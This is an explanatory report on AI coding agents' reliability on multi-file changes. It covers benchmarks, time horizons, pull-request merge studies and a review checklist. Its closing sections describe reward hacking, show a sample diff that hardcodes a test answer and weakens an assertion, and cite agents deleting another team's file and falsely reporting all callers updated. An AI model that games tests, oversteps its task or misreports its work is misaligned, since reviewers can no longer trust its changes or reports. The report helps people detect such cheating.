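For six of the seven agents, failed changes were longer than successful ones. The median was 897 lines for failures and 808 for successes with Opus 4.7, and 758 and 485 with GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex also made 13 edits in a typical failed run and five in a successful one, which suggests that it kept revising code that did not work. Opus 4.7 made about the same number of edits in failed and successful runs, so its failed tasks may have needed more code.

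This fits the finding that agents change too few files. An agent can write hundreds of lines in the files it has found and still miss a caller in another file, so a long diff doesn't show that the change is complete.

Many of the failures were close to passing. In 68.6% of Opus 4.7's failed runs, at least 90% of the tests the agent had written passed. GPT-5.5 had 19 failures in which all its own tests passed but an older test broke. The two agents had the same result on a task only slightly more often than chance would predict, and at least one of them passed 168 of the 199 tasks (84.4%). Trying a second agent may therefore be worthwhile when the first fails, if the project's tests are good enough to show which result is right. The 31 tasks that both agents failed often required changing the library's basic structure rather than adding code that fitted within it.

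### How small errors add up

Changes across many files are difficult partly because each additional edit is another chance for error. If a change needs *n* edits, each is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the whole change is right with probability *p*ⁿ. For a change with 20 edits, that probability is 67% if each edit is right 98% of the time, and 36% if each is right 95% of the time.

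| Chance that each edit is right | 5 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | 50 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

An agent would need to get each edit right about 99.5% of the time to complete a 20-edit change without errors nine times out of ten. An agent that looks nearly perfect on small fixes can therefore fail often on large changes, even if it is just as accurate on each edit.

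Real errors are not independent, however. Twenty edits that replace an old function name with a new one depend on the same decision, so nearly all of them will be right or nearly all will be wrong, depending on whether the agent understood the request. Suppose that it misunderstands 2% of requests and makes no other errors. The average edit is still right 98% of the time, and so is the whole change, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

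The WideSWE results allow a rough check, with repositories in place of edits. In tasks with two repositories, Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol fixed 63.08% of the repositories. If success in one repository were independent of success in the other, it would have fixed both in about 40% of tasks, which is close to the actual 43%. For tasks with three repositories, the same calculation predicts 30% and the actual result was 38%, but there were only 13 such tasks.

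When changes depend on one another, an early mistake can also lead to later ones, as in the continuous milestones, so an agent's accuracy may fall as the work goes on.

Compilers and tests improve the odds by exposing errors that the agent can then fix. A compiler translates a program before it runs, and in languages such as Java and Rust it rejects a call that leaves out a required argument. Suppose each edit has a 95% chance of being right, and automatic checks expose four in five of the faulty edits, which the agent then repairs. The error rate per edit falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of getting 20 edits right rises from 36% to 82%.

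The remaining errors are those the checks cannot detect. In the earlier example where `notify()` gained a required argument, a Java compiler would have reported the caller that the agent missed, whereas Python normally reports an error only when that line runs. Neither would detect that `config/schedule.yml` still starts the wrong job. Tests that the agent writes can also repeat its misunderstanding, as they did with the structured error record.

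In the SWE-Bench ProMax results, agents did not consistently do better in languages with strict compilers. GPT-5.2 in OpenHands resolved 75% of the C tasks and 54.5% of the Rust tasks, but only 19.2% of the Java tasks, compared with 48.3% in Python. This is weak evidence for or against the idea that compilers solve most of the problem, because each language has only 20 to 29 tasks and some sets may be harder than others.

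### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The most optimistic figures about long tasks come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

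A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR times people on a set of tasks, then fits a curve for each model in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time increases. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works unaided for 27 hours or reliably finishes jobs of that length.

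If a team accepted ten changes at that level of difficulty without checking them, about five would be wrong, and nothing in the horizon indicates which five. Higher reliability means shorter tasks. As an illustration, suppose that the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then have these limits:

| Required chance of success | Longest task, in human time |
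|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 95% | About 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 99% | About 16 minutes |

The real curve may be steeper or flatter, but most teams would want something much better than 50% before they stopped reviewing.

The tasks also differ from ordinary work on a large project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, and compares its human times with those of a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the code. Someone who has maintained the booking service for years might make the same change much faster, partly because they know the accountants' rule on receipts. Human time also doesn't measure how many files a task involves, since a 27-hour task might consist of one difficult algorithm in a single file.

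The 27-hour figure is uncertain. LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the pace of improvement barely changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that applies to the new tasks, the true figure could be between about 12 and 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes and those taking 30 are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

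The commentator Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter at work than in tests. At 80% success, Naam puts METR-style estimates at 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own work and 41 times the horizon in Google's. Those estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Shorter horizons at work are still plausible, because everyday work is less clearly specified than a test.

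### How much weight the scores can bear

A correct change can fail a hidden test. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work, while others cover so little that an incomplete fix passes. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault engineers chose most often was low test coverage, so a score can be too high as well as too low.

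The newer benchmarks try to avoid this. Wang and colleagues revised the tests in 88 of their 120 tasks, usually to remove requirements that were not in the request. One test, for example, had required particular words in an error message when the request specified only the type of error. The number of revisions suggests that tests taken straight from a project are often unfair to agents, and some unfair tests may remain. But strict tests cannot explain 28 of the 69 failures by Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol, in which the agent never made a necessary change.

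Benchmarks also leave out the user. An agent that is unsure whether a request covers one toolkit or three cannot ask, whereas a user in an ordinary session could answer in a few seconds. Benchmarks therefore probably understate how well agents work under supervision, mainly on tasks where they miss part of the scope. Being able to ask helps less when the agent does not realise it has misunderstood. Benchmark descriptions are also more precise than most real requests. Those in SWE-Bench ProMax average 685 tokens, about 500 words, and state which behaviour must not change.

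Scores also go out of date quickly. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the best result rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though faulty tasks make the later figure hard to interpret. In TensorBench, switching from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 raised Claude Code's pass rate from 42.7% to 64.8% and cut the share of runs that broke existing tests from 27% to 16%. The refactoring results come from models several generations old. Even the models in WideSWE are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so today's best agents probably complete more than 40% of such changes.

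Users can't assume that agents will complete nearly all changes across many files. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 in this hand-graded test, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The test shows that two models with similar benchmark results can perform quite differently on a particular team's work, though it did not include multi-file coding tasks.

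A team can get a more relevant figure by testing the agent on changes from the team's own history. It can pick ten changes that touched many files, restore the code to just before each one, and give the agent the original request. The copy should leave out the later Git history so that the agent can't find the answer there. The tests that developers added at the time, hidden from the agent, can then check its work, and a developer who remembers the change can judge whether a failure is real. Ten tasks are too few for a precise percentage, but enough to show which kinds of file the agent tends to miss.

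## What happens to agents' changes in real projects

In a real project, a person decides whether to merge an agent's change, whereas benchmarks use hidden tests to check it. Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can see whether a change was merged. Researchers have used these records to compare how often maintainers, the people who run a project, merge pull requests from agents and from human developers, and to follow the code after merging. Most of the pull requests date from 2025, so the results are for older models than today's.

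### How often maintainers merge agents' pull requests

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, searched GitHub for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code", which the tool can add to a pull request's description. They studied 567 such pull requests in 157 open-source projects, all from the two months after the tool's release in February 2025. They compared these with 567 pull requests that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without the tool.

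Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones, a statistically significant difference. They took about the same time on both kinds, with a median of just over an hour.

Of the merged Claude Code pull requests, 54.9% contained a single commit, which Watanabe and colleagues count as acceptance without revision. The other 45.1% had further commits, compared with 41.5% of the human ones. Revisions fixed bugs in 47.7% of the revised Claude Code pull requests, updated documentation in 29.0%, restructured code in 27.1% and improved code style in 23.4%. Some pull requests had several of these kinds of revision. The 45.1% may overstate how often reviewers asked for changes, because a developer can add a second commit without being asked.

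*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, January 2026) found a similar gap in a larger comparison. It used AIDev, a public dataset with 33,596 pull requests by five agents in popular projects. Maintainers had merged 76.80% of the agents' closed pull requests and 82.82% of the human ones. The agents changed a median of three files and the human developers four, but they changed almost the same number of lines (90 and 88).

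Results vary widely between agents around this average. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the same pull requests by agent. Its percentages are lower overall because they include pull requests that were still open.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
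| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |

Claude Code's rate here is far below the 83.8% that Watanabe and colleagues found. Their sample probably favoured established contributors, because they dropped 176 Claude Code pull requests for which they could not find enough human-written ones by the same developer in the same project.

Who submits a change is strongly associated with whether it gets merged. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the AIDev data and found that facts about the submitter accounted for 76% of the model's explanatory power for agents' pull requests and 69% for human ones. The most important fact was whether the submitter also merged the change. A ranking of agents by merge rate therefore partly reflects which people and projects use them.

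### Whether larger changes do worse

Pham and Ghaleb found no significant link between the number of files in a change and its chance of being merged, but Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged pull requests tended to change more files and lines. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) also found that larger changes were merged less often, even after controlling for the agent and whether anyone reviewed the change.

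The studies' statistical models are a more likely cause of the disagreement than their samples, because all three studies started from the same 33,596 pull requests. In Pham and Ghaleb's model, each extra commit lowered the odds of merging by about 5%. The model also included the numbers of files and folders, which tend to rise with the number of commits, so this effect may come from the pull request's overall size rather than from commits. The model did not include the number of lines or distinguish between agents.

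Pooling the agents matters because Codex supplies about two thirds of the data and has the highest merge rate. If its changes differ in size from those of other agents, a pooled model will mix the effect of size with the effect of the agent. Yoshioka and colleagues found that extra commits were associated with higher odds of merging for Copilot and Codex but slightly lower odds for Devin. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026), a study of co-authorship in agents' pull requests, recommends reporting results separately for each agent because pooled data can reverse an association.

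An analysis by Destefanis and colleagues, cited in Farrag's *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that each agent's larger changes were less likely to be merged.

However, the link between a pull request's size and whether it is merged is weak, at least when size is measured by number of files. In random pairs of one merged and one unmerged pull request from Ehsani and colleagues' data, the unmerged one has more files only about 10 percentage points more often than it has fewer. In their regression, each extra file lowers the odds of merging by about 0.1%.

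These are correlations, and large changes may simply involve harder work, so splitting a change would not necessarily improve its chances. But size can cause problems of its own. *AgenticFlict* (2026) reports that larger pull requests from agents are more likely to conflict with other people's concurrent edits. One maintainer in Ehsani and colleagues' sample wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

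### Why maintainers turn changes down

Maintainers often reject pull requests without explanation. Watanabe and colleagues found no stated reason for 64.1% of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests. Only four of the 92 were rejected for a clear technical fault. One of these bypassed the project's own method of converting data for storage.

Ehsani and colleagues classified 600 unmerged pull requests by hand:

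| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| No meaningful response from a person | 38% |
| Another pull request already did the work | 23% |
| The project's automated build or tests failed | 17% |
| The project did not want the feature | 4% |
| The code was incorrect | 3% |
| The code was incomplete | 2% |

The rest had other causes, such as licence problems, or were no longer available. Among the main types of work, documentation changes had the highest merge rate, at 84%, compared with 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

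Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests that had human comments. They found a clear failure by the agent, such as broken tests, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for a reason unrelated to the quality of the code, such as being a duplicate or a submission meant only as a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

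Some of those unexplained rejections probably involved bad code that nobody thought worth discussing, so the share of rejections due to the agent could be from 36% to 69%. A merge rate of 77% does not mean that the other 23% of the changes were faulty.

### How much human work is visible in merged changes

Peralta and colleagues also inspected 364 merged pull requests. In 288 of them (79.1%), they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or added a commit. In 28, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28, a reviewer committed changes directly. The remaining 20 were unclear. This definition of human work is narrower than that of Watanabe and colleagues, who counted any second commit as a revision.

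The 79.1% figure doesn't measure how carefully maintainers reviewed the changes, if they reviewed them at all. A maintainer who reads every line, runs the program and finds nothing wrong may leave the same record as someone who clicks "merge" without looking. A developer using a terminal agent can also correct the code before opening the pull request, and GitHub has no record of that work.

Agents are harder to compare because they open pull requests from different types of account. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, so someone else has to merge them. Pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually come from the developer's account, and the same developer often merges them. This may be why Peralta and colleagues found visible human work in 29 of 49 merged Copilot pull requests but only one of 167 from Codex.

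Across the AIDev data, Yoshioka and colleagues found that the submitter had merged 77.51% of the agents' merged pull requests and 57.63% of the human ones. Many of these pull requests may have had no second reviewer, although the submitter could have checked the code carefully. Farrag cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

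### What reviewers know beyond the changed lines

Farrag's own study, from October 2026, examined how often reviewers mention existing code that the change does not touch. In one example, an agent edited the documentation of Phoenix, an open-source AI tool, and a reviewer suggested highlighting a different function that was more commonly used for the task. That function was in a file outside the pull request, so someone who read only the diff would not have seen it.

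Among 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, 6.5% named something outside the change. The odds of a comment doing so were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the project's number of code files (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). Starting from 6.5%, that would mean about 8.6% in a project with ten times as many code files. Most of the increase was between small projects and those with up to about 3,000 code files.

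Human pull requests had a similar pattern, so the results do not show that agents need more of this help than people do. The 6.5% is probably too low because Farrag's program misses many references. It also cannot detect when a reviewer checks other files, finds no problem and writes nothing. The finding supports looking beyond the diff of a multi-file change, even when the agent's edits seem consistent.

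### Why a merged change can still be wrong

Performance fixes are useful for studying what a merge means, because researchers can run the old and new code and compare their speed. In September, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for coding agents' fixes in *Merged, Not Measured*. One of the 1,262 fixes in their dataset was for the scheduling service cal.com. The agent, Devin, reported that its change cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers looked at the change, and one suggested a stricter speed test. It was merged 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

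Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged performance fixes that had also changed a test. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement by the study's criterion, and three improved performance by less than the agent had claimed. The other nine produced no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. A performance fix should normally not change the program's results, though such a change is not always a bug.

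Because the sample has only 30 fixes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The sample is also unusual, because only 37% of all the fixes changed a test. It provides no direct evidence about other kinds of work, such as new features, whose results are often easier for a reviewer to see.

Maintainers had little evidence to judge these fixes by, because only 11% of the fixes in the dataset came with a performance test or benchmark. Fixes that included any kind of test were accepted no more often than those without one. Projects that had already merged enough of an agent's work accepted 70% of its fixes, compared with 31–37% where the agent had little or no record. Busy maintainers can reasonably rely on an agent's past work, but they can't tell from it whether the next fix is faster.

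### Whether maintainers would merge changes that pass the tests

A project can also reject a change that works. In March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-generated changes for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Every change in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

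The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which their projects had merged years before. They would have merged 68% of these, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 68% to allow for differences in judgement. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

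Some changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Many had poor code quality; for example, the code was wordy or did not follow the project's standards. This was a larger problem for GPT-5 than for the Claude models. Benchmark tests cannot detect most of these quality faults.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a developer can usually revise a change after review, so the result does not mean that half of an agent's work is useless. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The human changes for these tasks averaged only 17 lines, and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks. The study is evidence that passing tests should not replace review, but it does not measure how often maintainers would reject large changes from current agents.

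### Defects, reverts and duplicated code after merging

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects reverted (undid) 10.5% of 267 merged Claude Code pull requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of human ones. The difference is well within chance, so the revert rates give no sign that Claude Code's changes are much worse than human ones. However, 9.5% of Claude Code pull requests contained a code pattern associated with security problems, about twice the human rate. The rate for all agents together was only 2.9%.

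Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, all in Python projects. They looked for commits that later needed a bug fix. Agents' pull requests contained about as many of these commits as people's, or fewer, and most differences were not statistically significant.

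By contrast, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that agents' code in 182 repositories received more corrective maintenance and introduced more security weaknesses than human code. At any given time after merging, a line written by an agent was about 1.5 times as likely as a human line to be changed to fix a defect. The total rate of later changes did not differ significantly between the two. Projects that merged more code without review had a larger maintenance burden from agents' code, but that does not prove the lack of review caused it.

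In November, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined why such studies disagree. It followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and repeated the analysis in 88 ways. One difference between the analyses was whether they treated lines from the same repository as independent. If a developer deletes a 500-line file, counting each line as a separate deletion makes the evidence seem much stronger than it is.

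When Rahman and colleagues compared code across repositories and treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code. Only three did when the researchers allowed for lines in the same repository being related. Code from agents that work under closer supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

Their checks also weaken the finding about corrective maintenance, because it depended on how researchers identified later changes as bug fixes. Keyword rules matched human labels poorly, while language models matched them about as well as two people's labels match each other. There is currently no reliable evidence that agents' merged code generally has more or fewer defects than human code.

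Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality. Pham and Ghaleb found that later changes removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.10% of those that people had added. The median time to removal was three days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that this is partly because agents do more work on tests and documentation, which change often. Bad code can also survive for years if nobody uses it.

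*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used SonarQube, a code-checking program, to examine 1,210 merged bug fixes. Some agents introduced more new problems than others, mainly because they made larger changes.

Evidence on duplicated code is more limited. Farrag cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which agents often missed chances to reuse existing code in crewAI, a Python project, but one project is not enough to establish how common this is.

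### What experiments show about developers' time

Whether agents save time depends on how long the whole task takes, including any review and correction. METR's 2025 trial is the best-known attempt to measure this. According to its abstract, which appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

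Tasks took 19% longer with AI. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published estimates from it in February:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
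| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later estimates unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. These were probably the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, so the true gain is likely to be larger than estimated. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers worked on other tasks while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record.

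Surveys give much higher figures. In May, METR (2026) reported that people who use AI tools estimated a median threefold increase in speed and a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. These are opinions, with no comparison group. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The people and questions differed, but the contrast is a reason for caution. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

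Vendors' figures also need careful interpretation. Rahman and colleagues cite reports by GitClear, a code-analytics company, which suggest that developers revise AI-assisted code more often. The reports measure changes across millions of lines, but these totals cannot show how long anyone spent reviewing the code.

### How much work falls on reviewers

GitHub's records do not show how long a reviewer worked. Nachuma and Zibran found that the median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex pull requests, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. These times run from the opening of a pull request to its closing and include nights, meetings and other work, so a reviewer may have spent only ten minutes reading a pull request that took 13 hours to close.

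The median agent pull request in the AIDev data changed almost the same number of lines as the median human one, so size gives little sign that each agent pull request needs more review. Watanabe and colleagues found that 39.9% of the Claude Code pull requests they classified had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of human ones, which made Claude Code's harder to review in that respect. Claude Code's descriptions had a median of 355 words, against 56 for human ones, which could help reviewers or just give them more to read.

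Reviewer comments may be a better sign of extra work. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional comment raised the odds of merging by 2.7% for pull requests from humans but lowered them by 2.8% for those from agents. They suggest that a long discussion of an agent's change may reflect how much correction it needs. Farrag also cites research in which adopting GitHub Copilot increased both contributions to open-source projects and the time spent on coordination.

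The number of changes may matter more than the time each one takes to review. AIDev grew from 932,791 agent pull requests in one release to 2.7 million in a later one, which runs to October 2025 and adds another agent. If agents double the number of changes a team submits and each takes as long to review as before, the team needs twice as much reviewing time, even if the code is as good as its own developers would have written.

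## Checking a multi-file change before accepting it

Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, so a reviewer has to choose where to look first. In a change across many files, some of the worst mistakes are in files that the agent never touched. The diff does not show those files, so a reviewer can check every line of it and still approve a broken change.

### The review in order

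1. Restate the required behaviour. Before opening the code, write two or three sentences on what should change and what must stay the same, using the request or the approved plan. After reading plausible code, it is easy to accept whatever behaviour it happens to have.
2. List the affected places without the agent's help. Like a plan, the agent's own list leaves out whatever its searches missed.
3. Compare that list with the files changed. If the agent worked on a branch called `currency`, `git diff --stat main...currency` prints the files it committed there. An affected place with no edit needs an explanation, and so does an edit to a file that is not on the list.
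4. Read changes to tests and configuration first. The reviewer is about to rely on the tests, so any change to what they check comes before everything else.
5. Read interfaces before details. An interface is the part that other code depends on, such as a function's inputs or the name of a database field. If it is wrong, the code built on it will have to change anyway.
6. Run the full checks in a clean environment, meaning a fresh copy of the project with only the packages it lists. The agent's folder may contain a package that it installed but never listed, or a database column that it added by hand, and the tests might pass only there.
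7. Try the behaviour by hand, with at least one input that no test uses, since the agent's own tests may repeat any misunderstanding of the request.

The order of these steps is a judgement and hasn't been tested, but evidence supports several of them. Independently listing the places that need to change has the most support. Agents in the cross-repository tests by Wang and colleagues often left out a necessary change, and Claude Opus 4.8 in Xu's experiment missed callers even when listing them was the whole task. Reading interfaces first and trying the feature by hand are based on ordinary engineering practice, not on studies of agents.

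There is also good evidence that existing tests often don't run the code an agent changed, so a passing test suite proves less than it appears to. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the test suites of projects that had merged agents' work. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the 1,664 Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines.

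In Python pull requests that included tests, the agents' tests raised the share of changed lines that ran during testing from 24.8% to 34.5%. Only 22.5% of these pull requests showed any gain, and about three quarters of those without a gain added new tests that ran other code. Error handling had the weakest coverage, as 81% of error-handling lines in Python and 86% in Java were not run by any test.

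### An example with 14 callers

In a hypothetical booking service, `room_price(booking)` returns a price in pounds. The user asks the agent to add a required argument, `currency`, so that customers can pay in euros. The function has 14 callers. The agent updates nine, and all the tests pass because no test runs the other five. In Python, each of those five will crash the first time a customer or a nightly job reaches it.

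The reviewer can look for them with two commands:

```
git grep -n -w room_price
mypy .
```

The first command searches every file that Git tracks for the function's name as a whole word. The second runs mypy, a Python type checker. Mypy compares each call with the function's definition without running the code, so it can report a call that leaves out a required argument.

| Caller that the agent missed | Search for the name | Type checker |
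|---|---|---|
| `web/admin.py` calls the function directly | Finds it | Finds it |
| `reports/monthly.py` calls it inside a function with no type annotations | Finds it | Misses it by default |
| `jobs/invoices.py` calls it as `price`, a second name defined in another file | Finds only the definition of the second name | Finds it |
| `config/exports.yml` contains the name as text, and a program loads the function from there | Finds it | Misses it |
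| `web/quotes.py` builds the name while running, by joining "room" and "_price" | Misses it | Misses it |

Each method finds callers that the other misses, and together they find four of the five. The fifth appears only when somebody opens the quotes page, which is one reason to try the feature by hand. A coverage report on the changed lines would miss all five, because the agent did not change those callers.

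The search lists the calls but does not show which are wrong, so the reviewer has to look at each result. The type checker accepts any text as a currency, so it would pass all nine updated calls even if the agent had typed `"GBP"` in every one, including the one on the page where customers choose euros.

The agent could also have made the argument optional by writing `currency="GBP"` in the function's definition. All 14 callers would then run and pass the type checker, but some customers would see a price in the wrong currency. The reviewer would find this in the first line of the function if they had written down that the argument must be required.

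The reviewer can send the change back with a list of the missed callers. Rerunning both commands on the new version is worthwhile, since the agent may have added a caller while fixing the others.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also make the tests pass by changing them, or by writing code that works only for those tests. Researchers call this reward hacking because the agent satisfies the check without doing the work. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Anthropic researchers, explains that models sometimes learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards them for results. It adds that the industry has no general solution.

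*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark that gives the agent a folder with a programming problem, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent can edit all of them, so it can easily write a solution that reads the answers from the test file, or change the script so that everything passes.

In the booking service, the diff might look like this:

```
core/pricing.py
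+    if booking.id == 4021 and currency == "EUR":
+        return 11400

tests/test_pricing.py
-    assert room_price(long_stay, "EUR") == 39900
+    assert room_price(long_stay, "EUR") > 0
```

Booking 4021 is the one that another test uses, so the first change returns the expected answer for that test and does nothing for real customers. The second makes the test accept any price above zero. Other signs are less obvious, and most have an innocent explanation too:

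| In the diff | What it can hide | When it may be fine |
|---|---|---|
| A test disappears or gains a "skip" mark | A case that now fails | The team has removed the feature |
| An expected value changes | A wrong result that the test now accepts | The request changes that result |
| A test replaces the function with a stand-in | The real code never runs | The real function contacts an outside service |
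| New code catches every error and continues | A crash that becomes a wrong answer | The plan specifies what to do after an error |
| A settings file excludes a folder from the checks | Faults anywhere in that folder | The folder holds generated code |

The restated behaviour usually shows which explanation applies. If `room_price` now takes a currency, existing tests need an extra argument, but their expected prices in pounds should stay the same. If one of those prices has changed, the reviewer should ask why before reading further.

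A more mechanical check is to restore the old tests in the clean copy with `git checkout main -- tests` and run them against the new code. Some will fail because they call `room_price` without a currency. Each failure should match something in the request. Any other failure indicates either a fault in the code or a test that the agent weakened.

Deleted tests alone do not prove that an agent cheated, because people delete tests too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that human pull requests modify or delete tests more often than those with agent involvement, which more often add them.

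### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, published cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate of all.

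The scenarios cover more than tampering with tests. In one, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate is therefore not a measure of how often it weakens tests in coding tasks. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps between the leading models mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to dismiss. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

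The wording of a task may affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. These agents worked in teams and shared their work, so the percentages do not apply to a single session. The results are still a reason to describe the desired behaviour instead of writing "make the tests pass", and to start a new session after finding a weakened test so that the cheat is no longer in the context.

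Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents in ordinary use. A language model labelled 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they don't show how often agents tamper with tests because the total number of sessions is unknown.

How well reviewers notice cheating is also uncertain. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases, and that extra hidden tests added little. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspection and language models potentially unreliable. Both views can be right if blatant cases like the diff above are easy to recognise and subtler ones are not.

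### The agent's summary is not evidence

When the agent finishes, it usually reports what it did. In the example, it might write "Updated all callers of `room_price`. All tests pass." The tests do pass, but the agent missed five callers. The false claim need not be deliberate, because the model wrote the report from its context, which never included those callers. After compaction, the report may also draw on a summary of the work instead of the original results.

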